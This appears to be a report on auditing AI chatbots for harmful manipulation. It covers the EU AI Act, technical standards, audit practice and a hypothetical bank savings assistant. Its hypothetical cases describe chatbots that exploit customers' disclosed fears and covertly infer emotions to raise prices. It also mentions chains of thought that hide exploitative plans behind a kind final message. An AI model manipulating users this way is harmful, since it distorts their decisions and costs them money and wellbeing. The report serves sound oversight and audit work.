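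To apply this benchmark, authorities must use their own judgement to decide how the average person would typically react, although the European Commission advises them to consult behavioural research. They do not have to prove that a certain percentage of people changed their minds. Suppose an experiment finds that one customer in ten buys the commission product only because of the savings assistant's appeals to fear. That is relevant evidence, but no rule makes 10% a pass or a fail, so the auditor still has to explain why the result does or doesn't show that an average customer would struggle to decide freely.

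An average can also be hard to define when a system adapts to each person. The European Commission then allows authorities to examine the effect on specific individuals. This could matter for chatbots, which may use an argument on one customer that would make no sense to the next. An auditor should look separately at conversations in which customers revealed something the chatbot could exploit, such as a bereavement or a debt, because a random sample may contain very few such conversations.

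Distortion is less likely if customers can accurately explain the product after buying it, or if they make much the same choice with a neutral version of the chatbot.

### Is the harm significant?

The Act covers physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, whether to the person who made the distorted decision or to somebody else. It does not define "significant". The European Commission suggests considering:

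- how severe the harm is, including how different kinds of harm combine
- the context, and whether the effects accumulate
- how many people it affects, and how intensely
- how vulnerable those people are
- how long it lasts, and whether anyone can reverse it.

Lasting or irreversible harm is typically significant, while bruises or temporary discomfort generally are not. The same harm may weigh more heavily for a child or an older person. The European Commission gives no figure for financial loss, so auditors have no threshold for deciding whether a loss of €500 is significant. Its closest example is a chatbot that offers fraudulent products and causes "significant financial harms".

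It is also unclear how far small losses can be added together. If the savings assistant cost each of its 400,000 users €5, the total would be €2 million. The number of people affected counts towards significance, but the European Commission also says that the individual effects should always be material and significant, and a €5 loss is neither. Recital 29 includes harms that accumulate over time, so a customer who lost €5 every day for years would have a better case than 400,000 customers who each lost €5 once.

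The auditor can assess financial harm by examining account records, exit penalties and missed payments. Psychological harm is harder to measure, as the Commission acknowledges, and may appear only after the audit ends. Evidence that losses were small, or that customers could cancel for free, would count against a finding of significant harm.

### What connects the technique to the harm?

The auditor needs a plausible account of how the technique distorted behaviour and how that behaviour led, or could lead, to the harm. The account does not have to be proven beyond doubt, but the European Commission expects an objective assessment that uses accepted technical and scientific criteria. For example, if sales of the commission product rose after the bank launched the chatbot, the auditor has to consider both the chatbot and a rise in interest rates as possible causes.

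Harm from outside factors does not count if the provider or deployer could not reasonably have foreseen or controlled those factors. The European Commission's example is a user who becomes depressed because of events in their personal life that the provider doesn't know about. The opacity of a system can also affect the conclusion about causation. The Commission doesn't explain in which direction, but it would be odd if a company could weaken the case against it by making its system harder to inspect.

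Preventive measures matter a great deal here because the European Commission treats them as relevant to whether the company could foresee the harm and tried to avoid it. These measures include explaining clearly what the system does and where it fails, giving users controls, complying with other relevant laws, and following industry standards. They can also keep incidental manipulation outside the ban, as described above.

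Article 5 has no exception for companies that took precautions, and it covers both actual and likely harm. An auditor should therefore test whether the precautions work. A policy that forbids the savings assistant to pressure customers is evidence that the bank foresaw the problem. If transcripts show that the assistant often pressures customers anyway, the policy may hurt the bank's case more than it helps.

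### Exploiting age, disability or social and economic situation

Article 5(1)(b) separately bans exploiting people's vulnerabilities. This ban still requires a material distortion of behaviour and significant harm, but the auditor doesn't have to identify a subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique, or show that the system appreciably impaired someone's ability to make an informed decision. The European Commission explains that the vulnerability has already reduced that ability.

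However, the ban protects fewer people, only those whose vulnerability results from their age, a disability, or a specific social or economic situation. Age covers children and older people. The third category includes extreme poverty and membership of an ethnic or religious minority, and may extend to temporary situations such as unemployment or over-indebtedness. It doesn't include loneliness, because anyone can be lonely, although exploiting loneliness may still breach Article 5(1)(a).

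The system must also exploit the vulnerability. A chatbot that people with disabilities find difficult to use does not exploit them, and a system with an accidental bias against poor people does not automatically do so either. The European Commission takes a stricter view if the company knows that its system unlawfully discriminates against poor people and is likely to cause significant harm, but does nothing to correct it. Targeting people by a close proxy for poverty, such as a low-income postcode, can count as exploitation, but targeting them by phone model would not, because it is too weak an indicator of whether they belong to a vulnerable group.

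If both bans seem to apply, the European Commission looks at the dominant aspect of the case. A technique that would work on anyone falls under Article 5(1)(a), and one aimed at older people's reduced cognitive capacity falls under Article 5(1)(b). For the savings assistant, an auditor could compare how it treats customers over and under 70 who ask the same questions. Higher sales to the older group would not be enough to show exploitation, since older customers may have more money to save. The bank may also use a customer's age for her benefit, such as by giving her a slower explanation of the withdrawal terms.

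The Commission recommends a precautionary approach for vulnerable groups when the evidence is uncertain and the potential harm is significant. This partly conflicts with its advice to interpret the bans narrowly. A reasonable compromise is to keep the legal conditions strict but give early signs of serious harm more weight when they concern children or frail older people.

### Lawful persuasion and the hard cases

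The European Commission says a system that persuades rather than manipulates should explain its objectives and how it works, give people accurate information, and help them evaluate it. The system may also appeal to their emotions. Manipulation often benefits the manipulator at the other person's expense. Consent can make a difference, so a language-learning app may use subliminal techniques if it is open about them and its users freely agree.

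Most advertising falls short of this ideal, because advertisers seldom explain how their advertisements work. However, under recital 29, common and legitimate commercial practices that comply with the law do not in themselves count as harmful manipulation. An auditor therefore cannot prove manipulation by listing the ways a sales pitch falls short of the ideal.

#### The companion app

The European Commission gives examples of a companion app that could breach the ban and one that would not. The first imitates human speech and emotions, makes users emotionally dependent, and encourages addiction-like behaviour that could lead to suicide. The second also has a human-like design and responds to emotions, which makes users more engaged, but it is unlikely to cause serious harm or unhealthy attachment.

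The two apps could have nearly identical features. An auditor would have to follow users long enough to see whether, for example, they sleep less, withdraw from friends or become distressed when they try to stop. Time spent in the app is weak evidence by itself, because people also spend hours on things they enjoy. The Commission doesn't specify when engagement becomes dependency, and that point may differ between a teenager and an adult.

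#### The wellness chatbot

A chatbot meant to support a healthy lifestyle might exploit some users' vulnerabilities and encourage them to exercise excessively without rest or water, and one of them could foreseeably have a heart attack. The European Commission would apply the ban even if the provider did not intend this, unless the provider had taken appropriate preventive measures.

The Commission reaches the opposite conclusion about a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. Users may feel unwell for a while, but the long-term benefits outweigh this, so significant harm is unlikely. If users did not agree to the techniques, there may still be what El-Sayed and colleagues call a process harm, but the Act does not ban manipulation for that reason alone.

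Companies could use this balancing of benefits against discomfort to defend their products. The bank could argue that making withdrawals difficult helps customers save, and that this benefit outweighs a little regret. That argument is plausible, but locking up money is good for some savers and bad for others, whereas quitting smoking has well-established benefits for almost every smoker. An auditor should therefore ask the bank to show that the customers who bought the product benefited from it.

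#### Covert emotion-based pricing

The European Commission considers it manipulation if a shop's AI system secretly infers customers' emotions and offers them more expensive products when they are most likely to buy. If a system analyses emotions with customers' knowledge to give them better support, the Commission considers it persuasion.

The pricing could be manipulative without breaching the ban. A customer who pays €15 too much for headphones probably does not suffer significant harm. The harm could be significant with essential insurance, where the Commission warns that charging people on low incomes more can leave them with a serious financial burden. Unlike the rules on emotion recognition, the ban does not require biometric data, so it could cover a savings assistant that exploited anxiety expressed in a customer's typed messages.

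### Objections to the legal test

Critics find the thresholds vague. The Future of Privacy Forum concludes that the test has "highly subjective elements", particularly the idea that a subliminal technique may affect how people form values and opinions. *AI Act in practice*, by the German technology news outlet heise online, reports that undefined terms and open wording have left operators uncertain about what is allowed. There has been little enforcement to clarify the rules. In the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (May 2026), most of the member states consulted saw no need to change the list of bans, but they had few concrete cases to judge it by. The rules on enforcement did not apply until August 2026.

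Authorities enforcing consumer law have applied a similar test of distorted decisions for almost two decades without a numerical threshold, and a fixed number would let companies design systems that stay just below it. Consumer law is less helpful on significant harm, which it does not require. Until the courts rule on what counts as significant, auditors should write down before testing what they will treat as significant and why, so that a regulator who disagrees can apply a different threshold to the same evidence.

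Some critics also think the threshold for harm is too high, since a company could manipulate a very large number of people as long as each lost only a little. Defenders can reply that consumer law already covers much of this, and that more specific rules may follow. Euronews' *EU to blacklist ten online design 'traps', leaked draft shows* (2026) reports that a draft of the EU's planned Digital Fairness Act would ban practices such as fake notifications and free trials that quietly turn into paid subscriptions.

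The reply works best for shopping, but the objection seems right about political influence. A chatbot that covertly shifted people's political views might not cause anyone significant harm, and consumer law would not apply if nobody was selling anything. The Future of Privacy Forum makes the related point that political targeting could have a "significant effect" on citizens under data protection law without causing significant harm under the AI Act. Other laws regulate political advertising and online platforms, but they do not cover every private conversation with a chatbot.

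Accurate output can also mislead people. Suppose the savings assistant mentions an account's interest rate ten times but its withdrawal terms only once, in a long message sent after the customer has agreed to buy. Even if all of this information is correct, the ban can apply, because deceptive techniques include presenting misleading information and manipulative techniques need not involve any falsehood. The European Commission also cites the Court of Justice's consumer case law, under which accurate information may mislead if its presentation distorts the consumer's decision. Auditors should therefore check the order, emphasis and timing of what a chatbot tells people, and ask those people afterwards what they understood.

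An auditor should not close a case merely because nobody meant to mislead, since the Act's words "or the effect" and the Commission's guidelines both contradict the view that the ban requires intent. A 2025 paper on the "accuracy paradox" in language models does read the ban that way, which would make cases much harder to prove. The word "purposefully" gives this reading some support, and the Court of Justice has not settled the point.

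### The questions for the savings assistant

The ban applies only if all its conditions are met, so an auditor can start with whichever is easiest to check. For the savings assistant, that is probably harm, because the bank's records would quickly show how much money customers had locked up and what they paid to withdraw it. If nobody could lose more than a few euros, the auditor wouldn't need an expensive experiment for Article 5, though one might still be useful under consumer law.

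| Question | Evidence for a breach | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Which version did customers use, and who controlled it? | Logs of live conversations; instructions written by the bank | The conduct occurred only in an unreleased prototype |
| Did it use a manipulative or deceptive technique? | Repeated references to fears that customers had disclosed; late, missing or false withdrawal terms | Clear terms before each recommendation; rare errors that safeguards usually catch |
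| Was distortion an objective? | Instructions or training rewards that favoured sales through pressure | No such objective, although the effect could still suffice |
| Would it distort an average customer's decision? | More purchases than with a neutral version, and poor understanding of the terms | Similar choices with a neutral version, and good understanding |
| Did it distort particular customers' decisions? | Pressure tailored to something a customer revealed, followed by a change of mind | The customer had already chosen the product for her own reasons |
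| Is the harm significant? | A large share of someone's savings locked up; high penalties; unpaid bills or lasting distress | Small sums and free cancellation |
| Does a plausible link connect them? | Harm that follows from the purchase, and earlier complaints that the bank ignored | Causes that the bank could not foresee or control |
| Did it exploit age? | More pressure on customers over 70, or instructions that target them | Equal treatment, or extra help for older customers |

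In a hypothetical case, a 74-year-old customer with €30,000 in savings tells the assistant that she dreads becoming a burden to her children. The assistant mentions this fear in four of its next six messages. It also states the interest rate and withdrawal terms correctly. She commits €24,000 to the product for five years. Eight months later her roof starts leaking, and she pays a €1,900 penalty to withdraw her money.

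The transcript is good evidence of a manipulative technique, even though every fact in it is true. To show that the pressure changed her decision, the auditor would also need a comparison with a neutral version and, if she is willing, her own account. The penalty is more than 6% of her savings, and her age makes it easier to call the harm significant, but no rule determines whether it is. The leak was outside the bank's control, and the bank will say so, but a bank that sells a five-year product can foresee that some customers will need their money sooner.

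## Planning the audit with risk-management and ethics standards

The law specifies what an auditor must prove, but not how a company should look for harm or who should be responsible for this. General standards for managing AI risk provide a method and a set of roles. Nearly all of them let the company decide how much risk is acceptable, and few mention manipulation. Several ethics instruments include direct questions about manipulation, but they don't set a threshold for passing either.

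### The NIST framework

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, publishes a voluntary framework for organisations that build or use AI. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) divides the work into four functions, which a bank could apply to the savings assistant as follows:

- **Govern:** set policies and responsibilities for every stage, including who may change the assistant's sales instructions.
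- **Map:** describe the setting, the users and the possible harms. The bank would record its commission here, along with the 48,000 users over 70.
- **Measure:** test for the risks on the map and keep tracking them.
- **Manage:** decide which risks matter most, then reduce, transfer, avoid or accept each one.

Mapping matters most for influence, because a team that looks only for software faults will leave out the commission.

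On 9 December 2026 NIST (2026) released a draft of version 2.0 of its AI Risk Management Framework under a new name, the Super Intelligence Risk Management Framework. According to *AI Risk Management Framework Updated* (gHale, 2026), the draft keeps the four functions and their 72 subcategories, so organisations that already use version 1.0 will not have to change much. It covers generative AI and agents more extensively, and NIST is accepting comments until 8 February 2027. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation from the framework, so an auditor who relies on NIST's wording about false content should state which version it comes from.

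#### The generative AI profile

A companion document, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), applies the framework to generative AI. It describes twelve risks, two of which relate closely to influence.

NIST calls the first "human-AI configuration". It includes treating a chatbot as human, deferring to it too readily or becoming emotionally entangled with it. NIST suggests considering these psychological effects when ranking systems by risk, and recording any human images and mentions of human feelings in the interface. An auditor could search the savings assistant's transcripts for phrases such as "I'd hate to see you struggle". For a companion app, NIST's advice to consider users' emotional entanglement before shutting a system down may matter more.

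The other is information integrity. Content has high integrity if it separates fact from opinion, acknowledges uncertainty and allows readers to trace its sources. Many of NIST's suggested actions here concern provenance, or where content came from and who altered it. Tracking provenance helps against deepfakes, but it does little to protect a customer from a chatbot that quotes the correct interest rate while exploiting her fears.

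When the profile discusses manipulation of people, it mostly covers manipulation by malicious users. For example, NIST recommends checking how a system handles requests for help with manipulation, extortion or targeted impersonation. The twelve risks don't include a company's chatbot manipulating the company's customers, so the bank would have to add that risk itself.

The profile is more useful on evidence. NIST recommends studying how people perceive generated content and how they may act on it, and warns that laboratory results may not carry over to real use. It suggests setting minimum thresholds a system must meet before release, and documenting which risks the organisation cannot measure and why. The bank might be unable to measure distress that appears a year after a sale, and documenting this would keep readers from mistaking the missing result for a good one.

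Testing also has to continue after release. ExecutiveGov, a US government news site, reports that NIST researchers have identified six categories of monitoring for deployed systems, including human factors, such as how users interact with a system, and effects on society. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, the researchers' report by Rao, Keller and colleagues, is about the difficulties of such monitoring, so a bank should not expect a finished method from it.

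### The ISO standards

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have published three standards that an auditor of AI influence is likely to encounter. The best known, ISO/IEC 42001 (December 2023), sets requirements for an AI management system, and organisations can be certified against it. It requires an assessment of what an AI system could do to individuals, groups and societies, and an annex lists 38 controls, some of which concern that assessment. None is specifically about manipulation or persuasion. A bank could still cover both under effects on individuals, but if it didn't, a certifier would have little basis in the text for objecting.

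ISO/IEC 23894, published in February 2023, gives guidance on managing AI risk but sets no requirements. It adapts ISO 31000, the general risk-management standard, to AI. An organisation identifies risks, analyses and evaluates them, treats them, and continues to monitor them. The standard's annex of typical objectives includes fairness, privacy, safety and transparency, but not autonomy or freedom from manipulation.

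Another difficulty is that ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and the organisation sets those objectives. If the bank's only objective for the savings assistant were sales, a manipulative script that sold well would hardly count as a risk. The guidance encourages organisations to consider people outside them, but an auditor should still check that the bank included its customers' interests in its objectives.

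ISO/IEC 42005, published in May 2025, is better suited to auditing influence because it deals with a system's impact on people. It covers how to describe the intended use, foreseeable misuse, the people affected, and the likely benefits and harms. It also recommends setting thresholds for sensitive uses that need closer review. The bank could classify any conversation about savings with a recently bereaved customer as a sensitive use. It could record that decision under the standard, but the standard has no test for whether the assistant influenced the customer unfairly.

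### European standards for the AI Act

The European standards will carry more legal weight than ISO's, since a provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the matching requirements of the AI Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the standards now in preparation concern high-risk systems. Following them therefore doesn't create a presumption that a system respects the ban on manipulation, and they don't bind the savings assistant, which is not high-risk.

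The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286, a standard on quality management, in July 2026, and it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

CEN-CENELEC's draft *AI Risk Management* (2026), or prEN 18228, is the standard closest to an influence audit. It defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, and expressly excludes risks to the organisation itself. This avoids the problem with ISO 31000, because harm to customers counts even when it is profitable. The draft requires providers to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, plan their tests, reduce risks in a set order of preference, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

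They must also establish objective criteria for that judgement, but the draft does not specify acceptable levels. Neither its scope nor its table of contents mentions manipulation. The draft covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and covers property damage only when it can affect one of those. A customer who loses €1,900 in penalties has suffered the kind of harm the manipulation ban covers, but under the draft the auditor might first have to show that the loss affected her health or rights.

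The text may change, though perhaps not quickly. The *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), reports that the drafting committee finalised a version in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission. The committee then submitted the May 2026 version for public comment, and the consultation on the German edition, DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), closed on 11 November. Under the exceptional procedure in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a draft that receives a positive response can skip the final vote, and the committee then deals with the comments in the next version. A clause on manipulation requested this autumn could therefore miss the first edition.

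### Ethics instruments that ask about autonomy

The Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI) is the most direct of the general checklists. An expert group appointed by the European Commission published it in July 2020 for companies to use on their own systems. Its first group of questions, on human agency, covers whether a system could interfere with users' decisions in unintended and undesirable ways, cause over-reliance, create attachment, encourage addictive behaviour or manipulate people. A company that sees such a risk must then say whether it took measures against it.

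Answering these questions would have revealed the savings assistant's problem at the design stage, which using the NIST profile might not have done. But a company answers them about itself, and a bank that wrote a one-page policy and never read a transcript could truthfully answer "yes, we took measures." An auditor can fix this by asking for evidence with each answer.

UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, which its member states adopted in November 2021, is addressed to governments. It calls for special attention to the possibility that AI could be used to manipulate and abuse human cognitive biases. It also calls for people to be able to tell when they are dealing with an AI system and to ask for a human instead, and it asks governments to support research into the long-term effects of interacting with AI, particularly on children. A bank cannot be certified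 against the Recommendation, but it can still help an auditor defend treating manipulation as a recognised ethical concern in a country with no equivalent of Article 5.

In 2017 the IEEE, an engineering association, started P7008, a project specifically on nudging. The project defines nudges by robots and other intelligent systems as overt or hidden suggestions or manipulations designed to influence a user's behaviour or emotions. This definition covers both open suggestions and covert manipulation, so an auditor who used it would still have to separate them. A project isn't a published standard, so a company that claims to follow P7008 should be able to produce the text it followed.

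### Behavioural audits of deceptive design

None of these documents explains how to examine a sales conversation. An auditor can use behavioural science for this, because it has studied how the order of options, their colours and their defaults affect what people choose. *Deceptive choice architecture and behavioral audits* (Mills, 2024) proposes that regulators set broad principles for how choices are presented and use behavioural audits to check compliance.

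Mills prefers principles to detailed rules for two reasons. People experience the same design differently, so it is hard to call any design deceptive for everyone. Every choice also has to be presented in some way, so a rule requiring neutral presentation would be impossible to follow and might deter companies from using designs that help customers. Mills suggests three principles as a starting point.

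*Symmetrical burdens* means that leaving a service should be about as easy as joining it. If a customer can buy the commission product in four messages but needs a phone call and a signed form to leave, the auditor should ask why. Mills allows exceptions. Gambling accounts should arguably be easier to close than to open, and basic savings accounts may serve customers better if they are harder to close. The bank would certainly cite the savings exception, but its product isn't a basic savings account, and it would still have to show that customers benefit.

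The next principle is that a design may benefit the company as long as it also benefits the customer. Mills contrasts this with "rent-seeking" design, which benefits the customer far less than the company or not at all. Companies would have to explain how they measure the customer's benefit and show that this measure shaped the design. Finally, Mills would let a company force customers to do something, such as create an account, only if it could justify the requirement on request.

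There are two main ways to carry out the audit. In an auditor-led audit, people use the service as ordinary customers would and record what they notice. This suits services that vary from person to person, but when Mills and colleagues tried it on large online services, two audit reports differed on some of them. A checklist-led audit, such as the Behavioural Insights Team's 2022 audit of British gambling websites, gives more comparable results, but it can miss personalised treatment because each auditor may see a different version of the service.

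A chatbot makes both problems worse because it composes a new pitch for each customer. A checklist would suit anything that should never vary, such as whether the withdrawal terms appear before the recommendation, and open-ended sessions would suit the rest. Two auditors could separately play the same worried customer and compare notes.

Mills presents this as a research programme, not a finished method, and leaves open who should do the audits and how to measure customers' losses. Mills accepts that enforcing existing consumer law might sometimes be a better use of effort than inventing new audits. Neither a transcript nor an auditor's own experience of pressure shows whether customers gave in to it.

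### Developers' thresholds for manipulation

Some AI developers set capability thresholds in their own safety policies and promise to take precautions if a model reaches them. The three best-known developers have treated manipulation differently.

Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) describes the new "critical capability level" as a way to track models that could be misused to change beliefs and behaviour systematically, in ways that could lead to severe harm. King's stated reason for adding it is that models are getting better at natural conversation. DeepMind still called the level exploratory in March 2026. It tests models, including Gemini 3 Pro, against the level using evaluations based on its human studies.

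OpenAI, by contrast, dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, after rating GPT-4o a medium risk in that category in 2024. It explained that the framework covers only severe harms, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and that persuasion did not fit its criteria. OpenAI considers many of the problems with persuasion societal, and said it would handle them through its usage rules and by investigating misuse such as covert political campaigns.

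Anthropic acknowledged the risks of highly persuasive models in its Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024, but set no threshold because it considered the capability too poorly understood. It has since revised the policy, so an auditor should check the current version before citing that position.

DeepMind's work somewhat weakens Anthropic's reason, since there is now a public toolkit for measuring manipulation in experiments. But results in those experiments varied by topic, which makes it hard to assign a model a single level of manipulativeness. OpenAI's reason is consistent with its own definition of severe harm, but that definition excludes nearly all the harm that consumer law and the AI Act's ban address. All three companies have signed the EU's Code of Practice, so they must assess harmful manipulation for their most capable models regardless of what their own policies track.

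None of this gives the bank a usable threshold. Even DeepMind's level concerns severe harm, and the experiments behind it included explicit instructions to manipulate people.

### What a certificate proves

One objection to planning an audit around standards is that a certificate shows that a process exists, not that people are unharmed. For example, the German certifier TÜV Rheinland had approved the quality system of Poly Implant Prothèse, a French company that made breast implants. In 2010, French inspectors discovered that the company had been filling implants with industrial silicone and hiding this from the certifier, while its paperwork remained in order.

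An influence audit could fail in the same way without any fraud if nobody checked whether the assistant changed what customers bought. In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) make a similar point about their own scheme for grading auditors' independence, writing that a high grade on a badly designed audit produces only "well-attested irrelevance". ISO/IEC 42006 aims to make certifiers stricter, but that would not solve the problem if the standard they applied did not cover influence.

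A management process makes harm easier to find and harder to deny. It obliges a company to name someone responsible, keep records and state its limits in advance, so a regulator can later compare those promises with what happened. Some evidence from other fields suggests that such systems do more than produce paperwork. David Levine and Michael Toffel studied nearly 1,000 Californian companies for *Quality Management and Job Quality* (2010) and found that injury rates fell slightly at those that adopted ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management. However, total injury costs did not fall, and evidence about workplace safety may not apply to manipulation by chatbots.

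An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not by itself show how an AI system influences people's decisions, but the standards are still worth using. ISO/IEC 42001 requires organisations to decide what to monitor and to correct what goes wrong. A bank that chooses to monitor customers' decisions will produce evidence about influence, while one that monitors only uptime and complaints can hold the same certificate with almost no such evidence. An auditor should therefore read the bank's list of measures before its certificate.

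### A risk-register entry for the savings assistant

A risk register is a list of what could go wrong, with a plan for each item. Suppose the bank samples its transcripts and finds that 2% of users mention a personal fear while discussing their savings, and that the rate is the same for older customers. One entry might read:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The assistant keeps returning to a fear that a customer has disclosed, and she locks up money she will need |
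| People exposed | About 8,000 customers a month, some 960 of them over 70 |
| Measure | How often the assistant brings the fear up again unprompted; purchases compared with a neutral version; whether buyers know the withdrawal terms a week later. The bank reports each separately for customers over 70 |
| Threshold | Switch to the neutral version unless the bank can show that the assistant revives a fear in fewer than 1 in 1,000 of these conversations. Investigate if purchases are more than 2 percentage points higher than with the neutral version, or if fewer than 90% of buyers in either age group know the terms |
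| Owner | The head of customer protection, who can switch the assistant off and whose bonus does not depend on sales |

No law or standard sets these numbers, so the bank has to choose them before testing and defend them. Working out what they imply for customers makes both easier. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, the assistant could still revive a fear with up to eight customers a month. An increase of 2 percentage points would mean up to 160 extra purchases a month among the 8,000 people exposed. Some of those customers may have bought because the assistant explained the product well, so this result leads to an investigation rather than an automatic shutdown.

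The threshold also determines how many transcripts the auditor must read. If a random sample of *n* conversations contains no instance of the problem, the auditor can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. To support a claim that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, the auditor needs about 3,000 relevant conversations with no instances, read by reviewers who would have spotted one. A sample of 100 with no instances would rule out only rates above about 3%, or 240 customers a month.

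The choice of owner matters as much as the numbers. The head of savings products knows the assistant best but, as owner, would have to decide whether to switch off a source of their own department's income. The entry should also expire whenever the bank changes the model or its instructions.

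## Choosing the auditor and securing access to the system

Whoever can switch off the savings assistant should not also judge whether that was necessary, so the bank has to find a separate auditor. The auditor can examine only what the bank or the law allows. The choice of auditor and the access they are given limit what the audit can find, even before testing begins.

### Four kinds of auditor

An internal team has the easiest access. It can read the system prompt (the standing instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation), ask colleagues why they wrote it, and test a new version before customers use it. But the team works for people who want the product to sell, so it is better suited to frequent checks, such as rereading transcripts after every change, than to deciding whether the bank broke the law.

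A paid outside auditor may have skills the bank lacks, such as running experiments with people, and has a reputation to protect with other clients. But the bank chooses the firm, agrees on the scope of the audit and decides whether to hire the firm again.

Regulators don't depend on the bank for business, and they have legal powers to demand access, but they lack staff. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces a July 2025 statement in which the experts who led the drafting of the Code of Practice's safety chapter called for the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. A bank also can't schedule a regulator's audit for a date of its choosing.

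Independent researchers and journalists choose their own questions, but they usually study a system after its release and see little of its inner workings. *Addressing the regulatory gap* points out that they look for harm, whereas conformity assessments check compliance. The paper warned that the draft AI Act it analysed gave these outside investigators no right to data or models, while the Digital Services Act lets vetted researchers obtain data from the largest platforms. A university team could talk to the savings assistant through ordinary accounts, but it could not demand the bank's sales records.

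It would make sense for an internal team to check every change to the savings assistant and for an outside auditor to test, perhaps once a year, whether the assistant distorts customers' decisions.

### What the Code of Practice requires of model developers

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) sets more specific rules for signatories that develop the most capable general-purpose models. They must run their own tests and also have independent external evaluators test the model for each systemic risk, including harmful manipulation. The bank's auditor can borrow from these rules, although they do not bind the bank.

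Under the Code, an evaluator is independent if it has "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer and reaches its conclusions free from the developer's control. The developer may still pay the evaluator a fee, and the Code sets no limit on the share of the evaluator's income that can come from the developer. A laboratory that earns 2% of its income from the developer would probably qualify, while one that earns 80% probably would not.

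Evaluators need significant expertise in the risk, experience in evaluating models, and adequate information security. Those who need access to commercial secrets must also agree to protect them. The Code suggests several signs of expertise in an evaluation team: a relevant PhD or equivalent research experience, a published evaluation method, or three years' work in the field.

A developer can go without an external evaluator in two cases. The first is when the new model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a model that has already been through the process or was on the market before the Code. To claim this, the developer must foresee no materially different way for the risk to arise, find no higher scores on relevant benchmarks, and know of no other difference that would materially increase the risk. The second is when the developer searched early, for example through a public call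 open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This second exception could matter for evaluating manipulation, which requires people who understand both language models and human experiments.

The Code of Practice also calls for evaluators to receive, where appropriate, the version of the model with the fewest safety measures, its internal activations, and its chains of thought (the reasoning text that many models generate before answering). The less restricted version is useful because a refusal reveals little about what the model could do for someone who got past its safeguards. A chain of thought might contain a plan to exploit a customer's fear, even if the final message sounds kind. An auditor should treat such a plan as a lead rather than proof because, according to the Code, a chain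 of thought may not reflect how the model actually reached its answer.

The evaluators also need enough time. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods. Four weeks may be enough to test what a model writes, but recruiting people, having them talk to the model and asking them a week later what they remember could easily take longer.

Developers may not store or analyse the evaluators' tests without permission, which makes it harder to prepare a model for future tests. They must also tell the AI Office what access and resources the evaluators had, so the Office can tell whether a reassuring result came from a team with full access or from one that had only a chat interface and a week for testing.

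After release, the developer must still give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to its most capable released version and to the least restricted counterpart, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer. The developer must not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

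### Annual audits under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms and search engines to undergo yearly outside audits. The auditor must reach a "reasonable" level of assurance, which the Commission's audit rules define as high but not absolute, and give an opinion on each duty: positive, positive with comments, or negative.

Reported audit results have improved. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) covers 23 services. Between the first and second rounds, positive opinions on individual duties rose from 72% to 79%, and negative opinions fell from 11% to 6%. Negative opinions also fell on Article 25, the rule against manipulative design, but auditors still commented on remaining risks. There were no negative opinions on recommender systems in the second round, although KPMG still finds that platforms disclose too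 little about how they weight the factors in their rankings.

KPMG audits some of these platforms itself, and its percentages leave out the duties on which auditors reached no conclusion. The omitted duties can be important. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, reports that the accounting firm EY gave no conclusion on fourteen of Facebook's duties, including Article 25 (manipulative design) and the assessment of systemic risks, because the Commission was investigating them. EY reasoned that the Commission might have contrary evidence, but Holznagel finds no basis for this in the Act and notes that, by EY's account, Facebook had cooperated fully. The public therefore learned nothing from the audit about manipulative design on Facebook.

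Holznagel also found that auditors rarely interpreted the law. EY copied the text of each duty as its audit criterion and, where Facebook had defined a term, used Facebook's definition. The audit report on X (2025) likewise makes X responsible for "making interpretations, and developing benchmarks". If the savings bank had the same freedom, it could pass its audit by defining significant harm as a loss of more than €50,000.

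Testing was also limited. The Act requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that does not rely on profiling. Campaigners had complained that this option did not stay on after Facebook and Instagram users chose it, but EY's audit didn't mention the problem, which someone with a phone could have checked in an afternoon. In its report on YouTube, EY says it inspected documentation and code to confirm that the main ranking factors matched the published description, but it disclaims any opinion on the design or operation of the algorithms, which is most of what an audit of influence should cover.

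FTI Consulting, which audited X in the first round, was the only auditor to give negative opinions on the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks, according to *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025). X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on those duties and hired another firm, BDO, which withheld its conclusions wherever the Commission was investigating. Changing auditors is legal, and some other EU audit rules require it to protect independence. But a client has considerable influence over the next report if it can replace a critical auditor with one whose approach it can predict.

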